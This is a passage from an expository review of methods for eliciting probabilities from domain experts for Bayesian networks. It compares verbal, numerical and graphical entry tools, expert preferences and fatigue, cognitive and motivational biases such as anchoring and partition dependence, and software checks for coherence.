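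Nobody asked the specialists to type the same answers for comparison. Unlike the failed methods, the new one also put the questions in plain words, gave each probability its own line with more anchors, and let the specialists see a whole distribution together. By then they also had a year's practice, and the team had assured them that rough answers would do because a sensitivity analysis would later show which ones needed refining. Any of these differences could have made the work faster and more comfortable.

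My guess would be that the wording mattered most, but the case gives no way to check.

The researchers noticed that they seldom had to explain the questions once these were in words. The specialists also came to depend less on the scale. At first they often circled a word or put a mark near it. In the later interviews they marked the line and then wrote a number next to the mark, which is close to entering a number directly.

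Two specialists are also a very small sample, and because they agreed on each answer together, their separate judgements cannot be compared. Both co-authored the papers, so their praise for the method is not independent. The case is much better evidence that experts can supply 900 probabilities in about ten hours of interviews, which had seemed infeasible with gambles.

### A web tool for sinus disease

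In 2015 Cypko, Hirsch and colleagues at the University Hospital of Leipzig turned the Dutch method into software. Their paper, *Web-tool to Support Medical Experts in Probabilistic Modelling Using Large Bayesian Networks*, describes a program that generates the questions from a network. One side of the screen shows the patient's circumstances, and the other shows a percentage bar for each possible outcome. The bar has seven verbal anchors like those on the Dutch scale, but its ends are at 1 and 99, so an expert who chooses "(almost) impossible" doesn't enter a zero. The expert can also set any whole percentage. If the answers for one distribution don't sum to 100, the program rescales them.

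Three doctors used it to fill in a network on treating rhinosinusitis, an inflammation of the nose and sinuses. Two were experienced surgeons and one was in the second year of specialist training. The network had 75 variables and required 1,526 answers. Working alone, whenever and wherever they liked, the doctors averaged 7 to 12 seconds per answer and finished in 3.5 to 5 hours.

Cypko and colleagues count this speed as an advantage over the Dutch method, but the Dutch specialists discussed every answer, while each Leipzig doctor worked alone, and the questions were different for the two networks. The Leipzig doctors may also have answered too fast. Their answers differed by more than 15 percentage points on 501 of the questions, and by 50 points or more on 148. Average agreement was 0.16, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Cypko and colleagues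 call this "moderate", but it is "slight" on the standard scale they cite.

The doctors may simply have disagreed about the medicine. To find out whether the program had contributed to the differences, the group watched 20 other people use it on a small network about traffic accidents. They found 28 problems, six of which could crash the program or lead to wrong probabilities. Five people took only the first bar seriously, and four did not understand how the bars were related. With automatic rescaling, such mistakes would still produce a valid distribution, so checking the totals would not reveal them.

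Most participants first showed signs of losing motivation after 15 to 30 minutes and began to lose attention after 30 to 45. They had no professional interest in the network, so doctors might stay engaged longer. Still, the rhinosinusitis network took several hours, and the program required the doctors to finish each variable once they had started it. Seven of the 20 testers found the questions for a single variable too long. Letting experts stop and resume would be an easy improvement.

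### The same scale with other professionals

The Dutch researchers later used their paper scale with 38 pig-disease experts in six countries. They had built a network for detecting classical swine fever, with over 1,100 probabilities from a single Dutch expert, and wanted to know whether others would agree. *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2012) reports that they often did not. Estimates of how often infected pigs have tear marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.95. The Dutch expert had put the probability that a pig with an infected upper airway snivels at 0.20, while the average of the others was 0.74.

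The experts agreed much more on order. Of the 29 who marked all four questions about tear marks, 18 put them in the order the researchers expected from veterinary knowledge. Someone answering at random would do this about one time in 24. For the two questions about snivelling, 28 of 29 had the right order.

Some of the variation may have come from how the meetings were run. In one country a moderator translated the questions aloud, and a native speaker who later heard the recording thought the translations were sometimes inaccurate. The experts there may have given the probability that a sign would be absent rather than present. Some experts in the study also circled a word instead of marking the line, and the researchers could not turn these circles into numbers. A program would prevent this by storing a number for every click, but it would not make the word more precise.

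Chockalingam (2021) reports a different problem from a project on Dutch floodgates. The network was meant to help operators decide whether a faulty water-level reading came from an attack or a technical failure. Five professionals answered on the paper scale in a workshop, and five more filled in an online questionnaire. The scale was impractical online, so the questionnaire listed its anchors as choices, with an "others" option for any other value. Four of the ten left at least one question without a valid answer, in some cases because they chose "others" and entered no number. A slider or a required number box would have prevented that omission.

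### Recent projects

*Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes supplying the probabilities as the most burdensome stage of building a Bayesian network from expert judgement.

*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few recent projects with recorded times, at a Brazilian software laboratory. The researchers asked project managers and a developer for selected columns of each table and calculated the rest. Two managers took 93 minutes to answer for six tables, and a manager and a developer took 41 minutes for four. In a typical small table, the method reduced the entries from 27 to 15. If all six of the managers' tables were that size, they gave 90 entries in 93 minutes, or about one a minute. That is less than half the speed of the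 Dutch cancer specialists, although the managers also had to choose the columns and weigh the causes against each other. The researchers collected answers for a second method in spreadsheets but did not compare the times, so the project does not show which form of entry was quicker.

In other projects, the experts enter no numbers. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a network that helps robots assess casualties. Engineers interviewed three emergency specialists and turned their statements into probabilities. One specialist said, for example, that a leg amputation "almost always" causes severe bleeding. The specialists then reviewed the draft network, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand. This method spares the experts much work, but the engineers have to decide what "almost always" means. The Dutch cancer doctors used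 "improbable" for 5 per cent, although the scale placed the word near 15. The mismatch did no harm only because the doctors could see the numbers.

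## What users say they prefer

The two cancer specialists' praise for their scale is weak evidence of what other experts would like. Researchers have surveyed larger groups, but few of these surveys compare typing with dragging.

### Typing or dragging

After the cat-and-mouse experiment, the Pittsburgh students answered questions about how easy the tools were to use, how long it took to find a particular probability, and which tools they preferred. Wang and Druzdzel report that most, but not all, preferred graphical entry to typing. Wang adds that most also preferred the shrinkable table to the tree, and the tree was the only new tool missing from the final release of GeNIe 2.0. Neither account gives counts, so "most" could mean anywhere from 15 to 27 of the 28 students. Some students may also have rated the new tools favorably out of politeness, since they were answering to the people who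 had built them.

Students' opinions on the pie and the bars varied, which is surprising because they had been about a quarter quicker with the bars on average. Perhaps those who liked the pie were the ones who did well with it. The researchers had each student's times and errors, so they could have tested directly whether people do better with a method they like, but they published no such comparison.

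Wang suspects that the students who struggled to drag a bar to exactly 0.85 found typing easier because small mouse movements changed the value too quickly. Showing percentages beside the bars could make the problem worse, since a bar that stops at 0.84 then looks like a mistake. Wang planned a setting that would round dragged values to steps chosen by the user. With steps of 0.05, a bar dragged to 0.84 would snap to 0.85.

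### Adding words to a numerical scale

Two of the researchers behind the Dutch verbal-numerical scale tested it on students. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, gave 107 students eight puzzles, such as the chance that two people in a class of 20 share a birthday, and five minutes to estimate all the answers. About half marked their answers on the scale with words and numbers, and the rest used the same line with numbers only. The students then gave ratings from 1 to 5, on which higher is better:

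| | Arts, words and numbers | Arts, numbers only | Maths, words and numbers | Maths, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions were easy | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| The scale was a support | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| The scale let me express my answer correctly | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| I am certain of my answers | 3.45 | 2.92 | 3.69 | 3.33 |

When the scale had words, students found the same puzzles easier and felt more certain. But they did not feel they had expressed their answers any better, and even the arts students rated how much the scale helped them below the midpoint of 3.

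The words made people more comfortable and more confident, but not noticeably more accurate. The published averages and spreads imply a typical error of about 25 percentage points with words and 27 without. The researchers' answer key lists 14 per cent for one puzzle whose correct answer is 36 per cent, but correcting it changes these figures by less than a point. Students who felt more certain were no more likely to be right.

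Users do not always find one kind of scale easier than another. In an informal test that Witteman and Renooij mention, expert chess players estimated their chances of winning from given positions, using scales with words, numbers, both or neither. The type of scale made no difference to their answers, confidence, speed or ratings of ease.

### The survey of family doctors

In a later study, *Medicine in words and numbers*, Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) mailed questionnaires to 300 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) and got 86 back. Each GP read 15 short descriptions of common medical situations and estimated probabilities for them. Every GP used three scales in turn, one with words, one with numbers and one with both. At the end, the researchers asked which scale the GP would want for another 500 similar situations.

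Of the 80 who answered, 34 chose numbers, 26 chose both and 20 chose words. The researchers had predicted that GPs would prefer the combined scale to plain numbers, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Preferences did vary significantly with experience:

| Years in practice | Words | Both | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 12–18 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 19–25 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
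| 26–30 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Witteman and colleagues suggest that people with less experience are less certain and so prefer words, which sound less precise than numbers. This fits the cancer specialists' remark that they thought in words when unsure. But the GPs' confidence in their answers was unrelated to their experience, so something else may explain the pattern, such as how doctors of different generations learned about probability.

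The GPs' preferences varied widely. One wrote, "I feel the numbers force me to give a more precise answer." Another found the words disturbing, and a third would have preferred a blank line. One thought that words made unlikely events sound almost impossible, and had marked higher on the scale to compensate.

Such effects seem to have cancelled out. Twelve of the situations asked for a single probability, and the average answer was 52 per cent with words, 53 with numbers and 53 with both. The widest gap on a single question was between 57 with words and 76 with numbers, but on another question the answers with words were 13 points higher. Average confidence was also nearly the same, at 82, 80 and 81 per cent. The only sign of an effect came from one of the three situations with a list of possible diagnoses, where splitting the option "other" into separate diseases raised the total most with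 words and least with numbers.

The survey probably missed the most reluctant doctors, since a GP who hates estimating probabilities had good reason not to return the questionnaire. The GPs marked their answers on a line whichever scale they had, and the researchers measured the marks with a ruler, so the survey also did not test typing.

### Do experts dislike writing numbers?

Renooij cites a 1991 book by Cooke for the claim that experts dislike writing numbers for subjective probabilities. They would reportedly rather mark a scale or put a cross in a box, because a number suggests an accuracy they feel they cannot provide. Renooij presents this as experience and doesn't say how many experts had this preference.

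In their review *Talking probabilities*, Renooij and Witteman (1999) cite Erev and Cohen's finding that people like to receive probabilities as numbers but prefer to express their own in words. In another study in the review, about a third of people preferred numbers for both purposes, a third preferred words for both, and a third had the mixed preference Erev and Cohen found, so about two in three preferred to express their own opinions in words. These preferences were weak, and people were willing and able to use either form. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, also report that people prefer to convey uncertainty in words, but point out that words don't allow fine distinctions.

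An expert who prefers words to numbers does not necessarily prefer a bar to a text box. The bar stores a number as exact as a typed one, and if it displays "37%" as she drags it, she has the same reason to feel uneasy. If Cooke is right about the cause of that unease, hiding the percentages should matter more than replacing the keyboard with a mouse. Rounding typed answers to the nearest 5 per cent might help just as much.

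Other evidence suggests that many experts don't mind numbers. In the GP survey, 60 of the 80 doctors chose a scale with numbers, either alone or beside words. The cancer specialists began writing numbers next to their marks without being asked. Renooij cites von Winterfeldt and Edwards's observation that numerical probabilities cause discomfort and resistance among people who are not used to them, which suggests that practice would reduce the reluctance.

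Experts can also find a scale with words on it difficult to use. In *Supporting computer-aided decision making*, Ouwehand describes pig-disease experts in six countries using the verbal-numerical scale in groups. Some said they could not answer the questions even with help, and at least one walked out. Others marked how sure they were of their answer instead of how likely the event was, which produces wrong answers that look valid. Ouwehand blames this on the labels "certain" and "uncertain". Of 412 answers, 56 per cent were on one of the printed words, numbers or dashes, compared with 20 per cent of the cancer specialists' answers between 0 and 1. The specialists had researchers beside them to correct misunderstandings, and many of the pig experts were not working in their own language, so the scale may not be the main cause of the pig experts' difficulties.

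### Fatigue in a ten-minute task

Sachchmarga, Deleris and Ray (2011), in *“Optimal” Node Ordering in Bayesian Belief Networks*, studied fatigue in a project at IBM and Stanford. On a web page, they asked 73 students to fill in a network of six variables, each with two values, about their chances of getting a job at a top consulting company. The students took seven to nine minutes on average, depending on the order of the variables.

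Of the 68 students counted, 28 (41 per cent) reported fatigue. The survey may have raised this figure by asking students at which variable they had started to feel fatigue, with "No Fatigue" listed last, instead of asking whether they had felt any.

Students spent an average of 45 seconds on a variable with no parents, 58 on one with a single parent and 126 on one with two. These variables need one, two and four distributions, so the average time per distribution was 45, 29 and 31 seconds. The second parent added distributions but did not make each one much slower, and the students' confidence did not fall either. When explaining why their hardest variable was hard, 30 students cited the number of parents and 28 cited unfamiliarity with the subject.

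At 30 seconds per distribution, a variable with ten yes-or-no parents would take about eight and a half hours. Renooij repeats Cooke's advice to limit sessions to one hour, though the Dutch cancer specialists managed interviews of about two hours. Unlike the students, who were imagining a job application, the specialists cared about the result.

The order of the questions affected how carefully some students worked. One group started with the job offer, the variable the network was meant to predict, and reached its causes later. Eleven students in that group found the order confusing, compared with two in the group that started with the harder variables and none in the group that started with the easier ones. Four students in the job-offer group spent less than five seconds on a variable, which nobody did in the other groups. The job-offer group also had the shortest median time, so a quick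 session can be a sign of carelessness.

Sachchmarga and colleagues considered starting with the easier variables the friendliest approach, but half of the students who did so reported fatigue, compared with 36 and 38 per cent in the other two groups. With only 22 to 24 students counted in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

The survey also asked the students how useful they had found a probability wheel, a slider and a statement of odds, but Sachchmarga and colleagues did not publish the answers.

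### What preferences are good for

Experts may find a method easier because it requires less work from them. An expert who chooses "improbable" from a list doesn't have to pick a number, but someone else then has to assign one to the word, and her rating of the method would not show whether that number was wrong.

An expert's preference matters much more when it determines whether she finishes. If she believes a probability is 0.9 but gives up before reaching that column, GeNIe's starting value of 0.5 stays in place, an error of 40 percentage points. A few abandoned columns could easily do more harm than the small difference in accuracy found in Pittsburgh between typing and using the bar.

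Counting what people finish is a better way to compare the methods than asking how they feel. Typed boxes and Click-and-Drag received nearly equal ratings, but the number of charts people abandoned differed greatly between them.

Since the GPs gave much the same answers with every scale, letting experts choose probably doesn't reduce accuracy much. But an expert might want a bar for unfamiliar patients and the keyboard for familiar ones, so a single choice at the start may not suit them. MSBNx already allows this kind of switching.

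## Judgement biases in elicited probabilities

The family doctors' answers hardly depended on the scale, but an error can be the same on every scale. A doctor who overestimates the probability of a disease because she remembers a dramatic case will do so whether she types a number or marks a line. Psychologists call a systematic error like this a bias. Renooij distinguishes cognitive biases, which come from the shortcuts people use to judge likelihood, from motivational biases, which come from an expert's own interests. Some biases leave a recognisable pattern in a CPT, but many produce a table that looks normal.

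### Memorable cases and typical cases

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called availability. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the list had more people of the sex with the famous names. In a CPT, availability would tend to raise the probability of a striking disease in every column, so comparing the columns wouldn't reveal the bias. A program can help only by bringing in outside information, such as the disease's published frequency.

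People also judge how probable something is by how well it fits a type, which is called representativeness. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tasks, which Renooij describes, people read about Dick, a capable and well-liked man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description gave no clue to his profession, so the probability that he was an engineer was still 30 per cent, but the median answer was 50 per cent. The usual explanation is that people ignored the make-up of the group, an error called base-rate neglect, because Dick sounded equally like an engineer and a lawyer. But someone who divided the probability equally between the two professions would also answer 50 per cent.

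A Bayesian network gives some protection against base-rate neglect when the arrows run from diseases to symptoms. The expert gives the frequency of the disease in one table and the frequency of the symptom in another, and the program combines them by Bayes' rule. The HEPAR variable Disorder has no such protection, because the disease is the child node. An expert who associates harmful drugs with toxic hepatitis may overestimate the probability of the disease among patients who take them, forgetting how rare it is. The program could use her table to work out what share of all patients would have toxic hepatitis, which she may know better than the figure for any one column.

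Representativeness also produces the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and in 1983 reported that 85 per cent of 142 students thought her likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this is impossible. A network cannot contain the same contradiction, because it calculates

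P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller)

and the second factor is never more than 1. If Linda's description has led the expert to set that factor too high, though, the product is too high as well.

A related error is to give P(A | B) when the question asks for P(B | A). In 1982 David Eddy described a mammogram problem in which 1 per cent of the women had breast cancer, and the test was positive for about 79 per cent of women with cancer and 10 per cent of women without it. He reported that about 95 of 100 doctors put the probability of cancer after a positive test at about 75 per cent, close to the 79 per cent that answers the reverse question. The correct answer is about 8 per cent. A reversed answer in a CPT is still a number between 0 and 1, so checking for valid probabilities won't catch it. A program can make the mistake less likely by naming the group first ("of the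 patients who take these drugs…") and showing the reverse question beside it, so that the expert notices the difference.

### Drifting towards equal shares

Another bias comes from the list of outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that a person who has to spread probability over n outcomes typically starts by giving each of them 1/n, which they call the ignorance prior, and then adjusts too little for what she knows. Her answers therefore depend on how someone divided up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence.

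Even members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose subject includes methods of elicitation, gave probabilities that depended on how the possible outcomes were divided into ranges. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that members assigned probabilities to five ranges for the society's size in five years' time. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was a single range, and its median probability was 12 per cent. For the other half, four of the five ranges were above 1,000, and the median total for those four was 27 per cent.

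A simple formula describes the drift. Let q be what the expert would say without it, and let w be the weight she puts on equal shares. For an event that covers k of the n listed outcomes,

answer = w × k/n + (1 − w) × q

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this type. For the society's members, the two medians give 0.12 = 0.2w + (1 − w)q and 0.27 = 0.8w + (1 − w)q. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.15 = 0.6w, so w is 0.25 and q is about 0.09. These estimates are rough because the medians come from different people.

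Knowledge of the subject reduces the drift toward equal shares. In another study, MBA students estimated the probability that a share index would end the year at 4,000 or below. This outcome made up either one of the four ranges they were given or three of them. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median estimates were 25 and 75 per cent, exactly the equal shares, so w was 1. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25 and 50 per cent, so w was 0.5.

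Suppose a liver specialist has a w of 0.25, like the society's members, and her beliefs match the HEPAR column for patients with gallstones who take no harmful drugs. With six diseases, the equal share is 0.167, and she would enter:

| Disorder | Belief | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Active hepatitis | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Active chronic hepatitis | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| Toxic hepatitis | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Alcoholic steatosis | 0.038 | 0.070 |
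| Functional hyperbilirubinaemia | 0.038 | 0.070 |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis | 0.725 | 0.585 |

The two rarest diseases have become 11 times as likely, but the entries still sum to 1, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. The modeller's choice of categories also affects the probabilities. Here the first two diseases have a combined probability of 0.230, but if the modeller had merged them into one value, leaving five, the formula would give 0.196.

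Psychologists first noticed this effect in fault trees, which list possible reasons for a failure, such as a car not starting. When researchers removed some causes from the list, people did not move enough of their probability to "all other causes". The usual explanation was availability, that is, people forget causes they cannot see. Fox and Clemen doubted that availability fully explained the effect, and tested it with a question about which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. According to Fox and colleagues, naming Harvard, Stanford and others inside the single option "a school other than Wharton" did not raise its probability, but giving each of those schools its own line did. So a program probably can't remove the effect just by reminding the expert what a broad category includes.

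Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked students how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the next week. The median answer was 30 per cent for the wording "Sunday will be hotter than any other day", which suggests two possibilities, and 15 per cent for "The hottest day will be Sunday", which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this test and others like it with 603 Americans. The medians for Sunday were 24 and 15 per cent, and most of the other questions about probabilities also showed an effect, though usually a smaller one than in the original. A question about share prices and a choice between two bets showed no clear difference. The replication suggests that the effects of wording are modest. It is less relevant to the effects of listing outcomes, which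 everyone filling in a CPT has to use.

Fox suggests in *Partition-Edit-Count* that people judge a conditional probability by crossing out the possibilities the condition excludes, counting those that remain and answering with a ratio. Irrelevant information and the way events were grouped both changed people's answers. An expert filling in a CPT could therefore give different answers from column to column because of a parent that makes no difference to the disease.

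### Starting values that look like answers

GeNIe 2.0 and AgenaRisk fill every new column with equal probabilities, which are the same values as the ignorance prior. For a variable with six states, an expert who would have started from one sixth anyway also sees 0.167 on the screen.

People can anchor on a starting number, adjusting too little from it, even when it is obviously meaningless. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A value supplied by modelling software looks less arbitrary than a spin of a wheel, so it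 might influence people more, but no experiment described so far has measured this with a CPT.

An expert may leave a column of six 0.167s because she never touched it, because she judged the six outcomes equally likely, or because she knows so little about these patients that she fell back on equal shares, as the students did with the Jakarta index. Blank starting cells would identify the untouched columns, but a program has to ask how much she knows about such patients to tell the other two cases apart.

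Blank cells remove the anchor on the screen, but the list of six diseases still suggests a probability of one sixth for each. One way to measure the drift towards equal probabilities is to ask about the same patients twice with different groupings, for instance with hepatitis first as one value and later as three. Averaging the two answers would make the result depend less on either grouping, but it requires more questions.

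Researchers have also tried to correct the answers afterwards. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and proposed corrections based on models of judgement. With the formula above, the correction for a single outcome is

q = (answer − w/n) / (1 − w)

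This correction works for the specialist if her w is 0.25. If she is free of the bias and correctly types 0.004, it gives −0.05, which is not a probability. The correction therefore needs a good estimate of w for each expert, and probably for each subject she knows. Asking for lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number does not avoid the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence in those answers too.

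### The middle and the ends of a scale

Marked scales add their own biases. Renooij describes a centering effect, in which people favour the middle of the scale, and a spacing effect, in which they arrange several marks on one line to look tidy. Four evenly spaced marks at 20, 40, 60 and 80 add up to 200, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A program could flag columns with such regular steps. Giving each probability its own line, as the Dutch team did, prevents the spacing effect.

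Centering is harder to recognise because some answers near 50 are sincere. When Ding and Feldman asked whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the week, 19 per cent of people answered within five points of 50, though nothing favoured Sunday over the other six days. They interpret these answers as a sign that people saw two equal possibilities, but a habit of marking the middle would produce the same numbers. A program could look for an excess of answers near 0.5 in a CPT and ask the expert whether she means "as likely as not" or "I don't know".

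People tend to overestimate small probabilities. The same replication asked how likely IBM was to rise more than any other share in the Dow Jones index, which has 30. If all 30 were equally likely to rise most, the probability for each would be about 3 per cent. The median answers were 10 and 5 per cent, depending on the wording, and the averages were 20 and 18. If people gave all 30 shares an average of 18 per cent, the total would be 540 per cent instead of 100. Part of the difficulty is that people have little to compare rare events with. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives this explanation for people's trouble with the tails of distributions.

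When a program asks for the probability of each outcome separately, overestimates push the total above 1, and rescaling doesn't correct them. Suppose an expert believes that one disease has a probability of 0.70 and five others have 0.06 each, but she answers 0.70 for the first and 0.10 for each of the others. The total is 1.20, so the program rescales her answers to 0.58 and 0.08. The five small probabilities are still too high, and the large one, which she had right, is now too low. Using a magnified scale for rare outcomes or asking for odds both seem to be better remedies.

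Overconfidence pushes answers the other way, towards 0 and 1, and Renooij reports that it is worst at those extremes. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to state the odds that their answers to general questions were right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but they were right only 81 to 88 per cent of the time. The same expert can make both errors in one column, by typing 0 for an outcome she has never seen and 0.05 for one she has seen once in 500 cases.

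Overconfidence can leave too many 0s and 1s in a CPT, but these are only a hint of it because some are true by definition, like those in the Dutch table for the stage of the cancer. A program can ask the expert to confirm that an outcome with a probability of 0 is impossible. Less extreme overconfidence, such as 0.95 where 0.80 would be right, leaves no sign. Renooij recommends also asking about the opposite outcome, which may prompt the expert to think of reasons she could be wrong.

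### Whether drawing avoids these biases

The argument for graphical entry is that if the tool hides the percentages, experts have no visible number to anchor on and can't enter 0.5, 0.9 or another round figure out of habit. They have to think about how likely one outcome is compared with another.

However, an expert may think of a number anyway and set the wheel to match it, as Renooij notes. People seem to judge coloured areas well enough to do this. Dstl describes a 1961 experiment in which Shuford projected grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds at a time and asked what share was red. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate was usually within 5 percentage points of the truth. Individuals may have done worse, since averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. But an expert who has "about 30 per cent" in mind can evidently set a disc close to that, and the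 setting will then include any bias in her estimate.

The other reply is that the starting picture is itself an anchor, because six equal slices suggest a probability of one sixth each, just as six cells containing 0.167 do. The picture may even be the stronger anchor if people stop dragging too soon, as the Pittsburgh students may have done with the bars.

The experiments provide little support for a general advantage of graphical methods over typing numbers. Hu and Simmons found that sliders introduced a bias towards the first bin. The best evidence for graphical methods concerns overconfidence. Goldstein and Rothschild got much more realistic ranges from people who stacked balls than from people who typed values, but the people who typed had a harder question to answer. A bar seems unlikely to help with availability, base-rate neglect or reversed conditions, because experts make these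 errors before they enter an answer.

### Asking how many out of 100

Changing how a question is asked could prevent some biases. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people keep track of how often things happen almost automatically, while probabilities are a recent and unnatural format. On this view, many biases come from the wording. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students problems like Eddy's in two forms. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases when the problems used percentages, and in 46 per cent when they used counts, such as "10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive".

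Gigerenzer makes similar claims about overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. Renooij reports that most people give a smaller number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers when asked how many of 100 people like Linda are in each group.

Later work supports a weaker claim. In 2017 McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles and found that people answered correctly in about 24 per cent of cases with counts and 4 per cent with probabilities. Counts therefore help a great deal, but most people still fail. In 2001 Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman studied the conjunction fallacy using tests they had agreed on, although Hertwig and Kahneman expected different results. They found that asking for frequencies did not reliably remove the error. A later replication found the fallacy again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and did not support the idea that people simply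 misread "and".

Most of this evidence also comes from a different task. The students had all the numbers in front of them and had to combine them, whereas an expert filling in a CPT has to produce the numbers, which the network then combines. Asking her "of 100 such patients, how many…" could make it clear which group she is counting, which should reduce reversed answers, and could remind her that the 100 patients have to be divided among the diseases. It does neither if she can't imagine 100 such patients, as the cancer specialists often could not.

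### Training experts and warning them

Motivational bias also begins before the expert answers. She may fear for her job if the project fails, or feel that an expert ought not to sound unsure. In 1993 Loewenstein and co-workers gave people the same file on a road accident and assigned them the role of plaintiff or defendant. They offered a bonus for correctly predicting the judge's award, which could be up to $100,000. The plaintiffs' predictions were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants'. A surgeon's estimate of how often her own operations go wrong could be biased in the same way, and her probability table would not reveal it. The remedies are to choose experts with no stake in the result and, as Renooij advises, to explain that the researchers want an honest assessment and not a promise.

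A table can obey every law of probability and still contain errors from availability, base-rate neglect, reversed conditions, motivational bias and moderate overconfidence. Software that analyses only the answers cannot detect these errors. Reducing them requires better questions, training, or feedback on answers that someone can check.

Renooij recommends that experts practise on events with known frequencies, so that they can see their own errors, and that some of these events come from the network's own subject. Such events are often hard to find, because many events in a network are unobservable. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested feedback in 1980 by giving people 11 sessions of 200 probability questions each. Their calibration improved considerably, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback, but it carried over only modestly to some related tasks and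 not at all to others. One session with feedback therefore looks worthwhile if the practice questions resemble the real ones. Only warning experts about the biases looks less promising. If decision analysts, who know these biases well, still drift towards dividing probability equally, doctors who have only read an explanation probably will too.

The most complete attempt to build such measures into software is a US patent application, Trahan and Engelmann (2009), in *System and Method For Eliciting Subjective Probabilities*. Their program first asks about the expert's background. A training session then explains availability and the tendency to give recent events too much weight, and takes her through a practice question with pop-up advice. After that, she answers on a slider with the Dutch scale's words on one side and its numbers on the other. Several features target particular biases:

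- The slider starts at a random position for each question, to weaken anchoring.
- The words and numbers sit slightly out of line, so that the expert is less tempted to choose one for convenience.
- The program can magnify part of the scale when it expects a very low or very high answer.
- It asks for one probability at a time, to prevent the spacing effect. With three or more outcomes, it hides the bar chart until she has entered the last one.
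- It asks first about the parent combinations in which the outcome is most and least likely, and shades the scale beyond those two answers. An expert who later wants to answer in the shaded part has to give a reason.

Starting a slider at a random position could itself bias an expert's answers. Suppose her answer is nine-tenths her belief and one-tenth the starting position. Random positions average 0.5, so a belief of 0.05 would become 0.095 on average. With six outcomes, starting at the equal share would give 0.062, which is closer to her belief. Random starts are useful mainly because a program can record them and measure how far each expert's answers follow them.

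The shading creates two new anchors. If the expert's first answer is 72 per cent and should have been 85, any later answer between the two requires a written explanation, and many experts will presumably stay below 72 to avoid writing one. The modeller must also know in advance which combinations are the extremes. Asking for one outcome at a time makes it easier for the probabilities to total more than 100 per cent, as Trahan and Engelmann acknowledge, and it removes the overview that the Dutch specialists had when they spread their pages across a table.

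The application reports no test of whether any of this reduces bias. Experts can get through the procedure, since software of this kind collected 296 probabilities from 25 plastics experts for a network about a moulding defect. The network performed as its builders expected, but it could have done so for many reasons other than the warnings or the random starts, so its performance doesn't show that either improved any answers. A proper test would need little extra programming, because the system can already assign experts at random to different sets of questions and could also give the warnings to only half of them.

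## Inconsistencies that software can detect and repair

Any program can reject a probability of 1.3 or a column that sums to 0.9. If every entry in a Bayesian network's tables lies between 0 and 1 and every column sums to 1, the tables are always consistent with one another. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000) explain in *Sensitivity analysis* that such tables define exactly one joint distribution that respects the independences in the graph.

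The reason is easiest to see with two variables, a disease D and a test T whose result depends on D. Multiplying their probability tables gives four joint probabilities. The two for patients with the disease add up to P(D), because the column for those patients sums to 1. The two for the other patients add up to P(not D) for the same reason, so all four add up to 1. In a larger network, the same summation removes the variables one at a time, starting with those that have no children.

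A doctor who types 0.90 where she meant 0.09 has still supplied a coherent network. To find her mistake, a program needs information that the tables don't require, either the answer to a redundant question or a statement of the pattern her numbers should follow.

### One question too many

Suppose an expert says that P(D) = 0.10, P(T given D) = 0.90 and P(T given not D) = 0.20, where T means a positive result. These three numbers fill both tables, and they imply that

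P(T) = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

P(D given T) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 0.33

The program now asks how many patients test positive overall, and she says 40 per cent. Her four answers are incoherent. The program could show her the conflict as counts for 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 90 |
| Without the disease | 900 | 180 |
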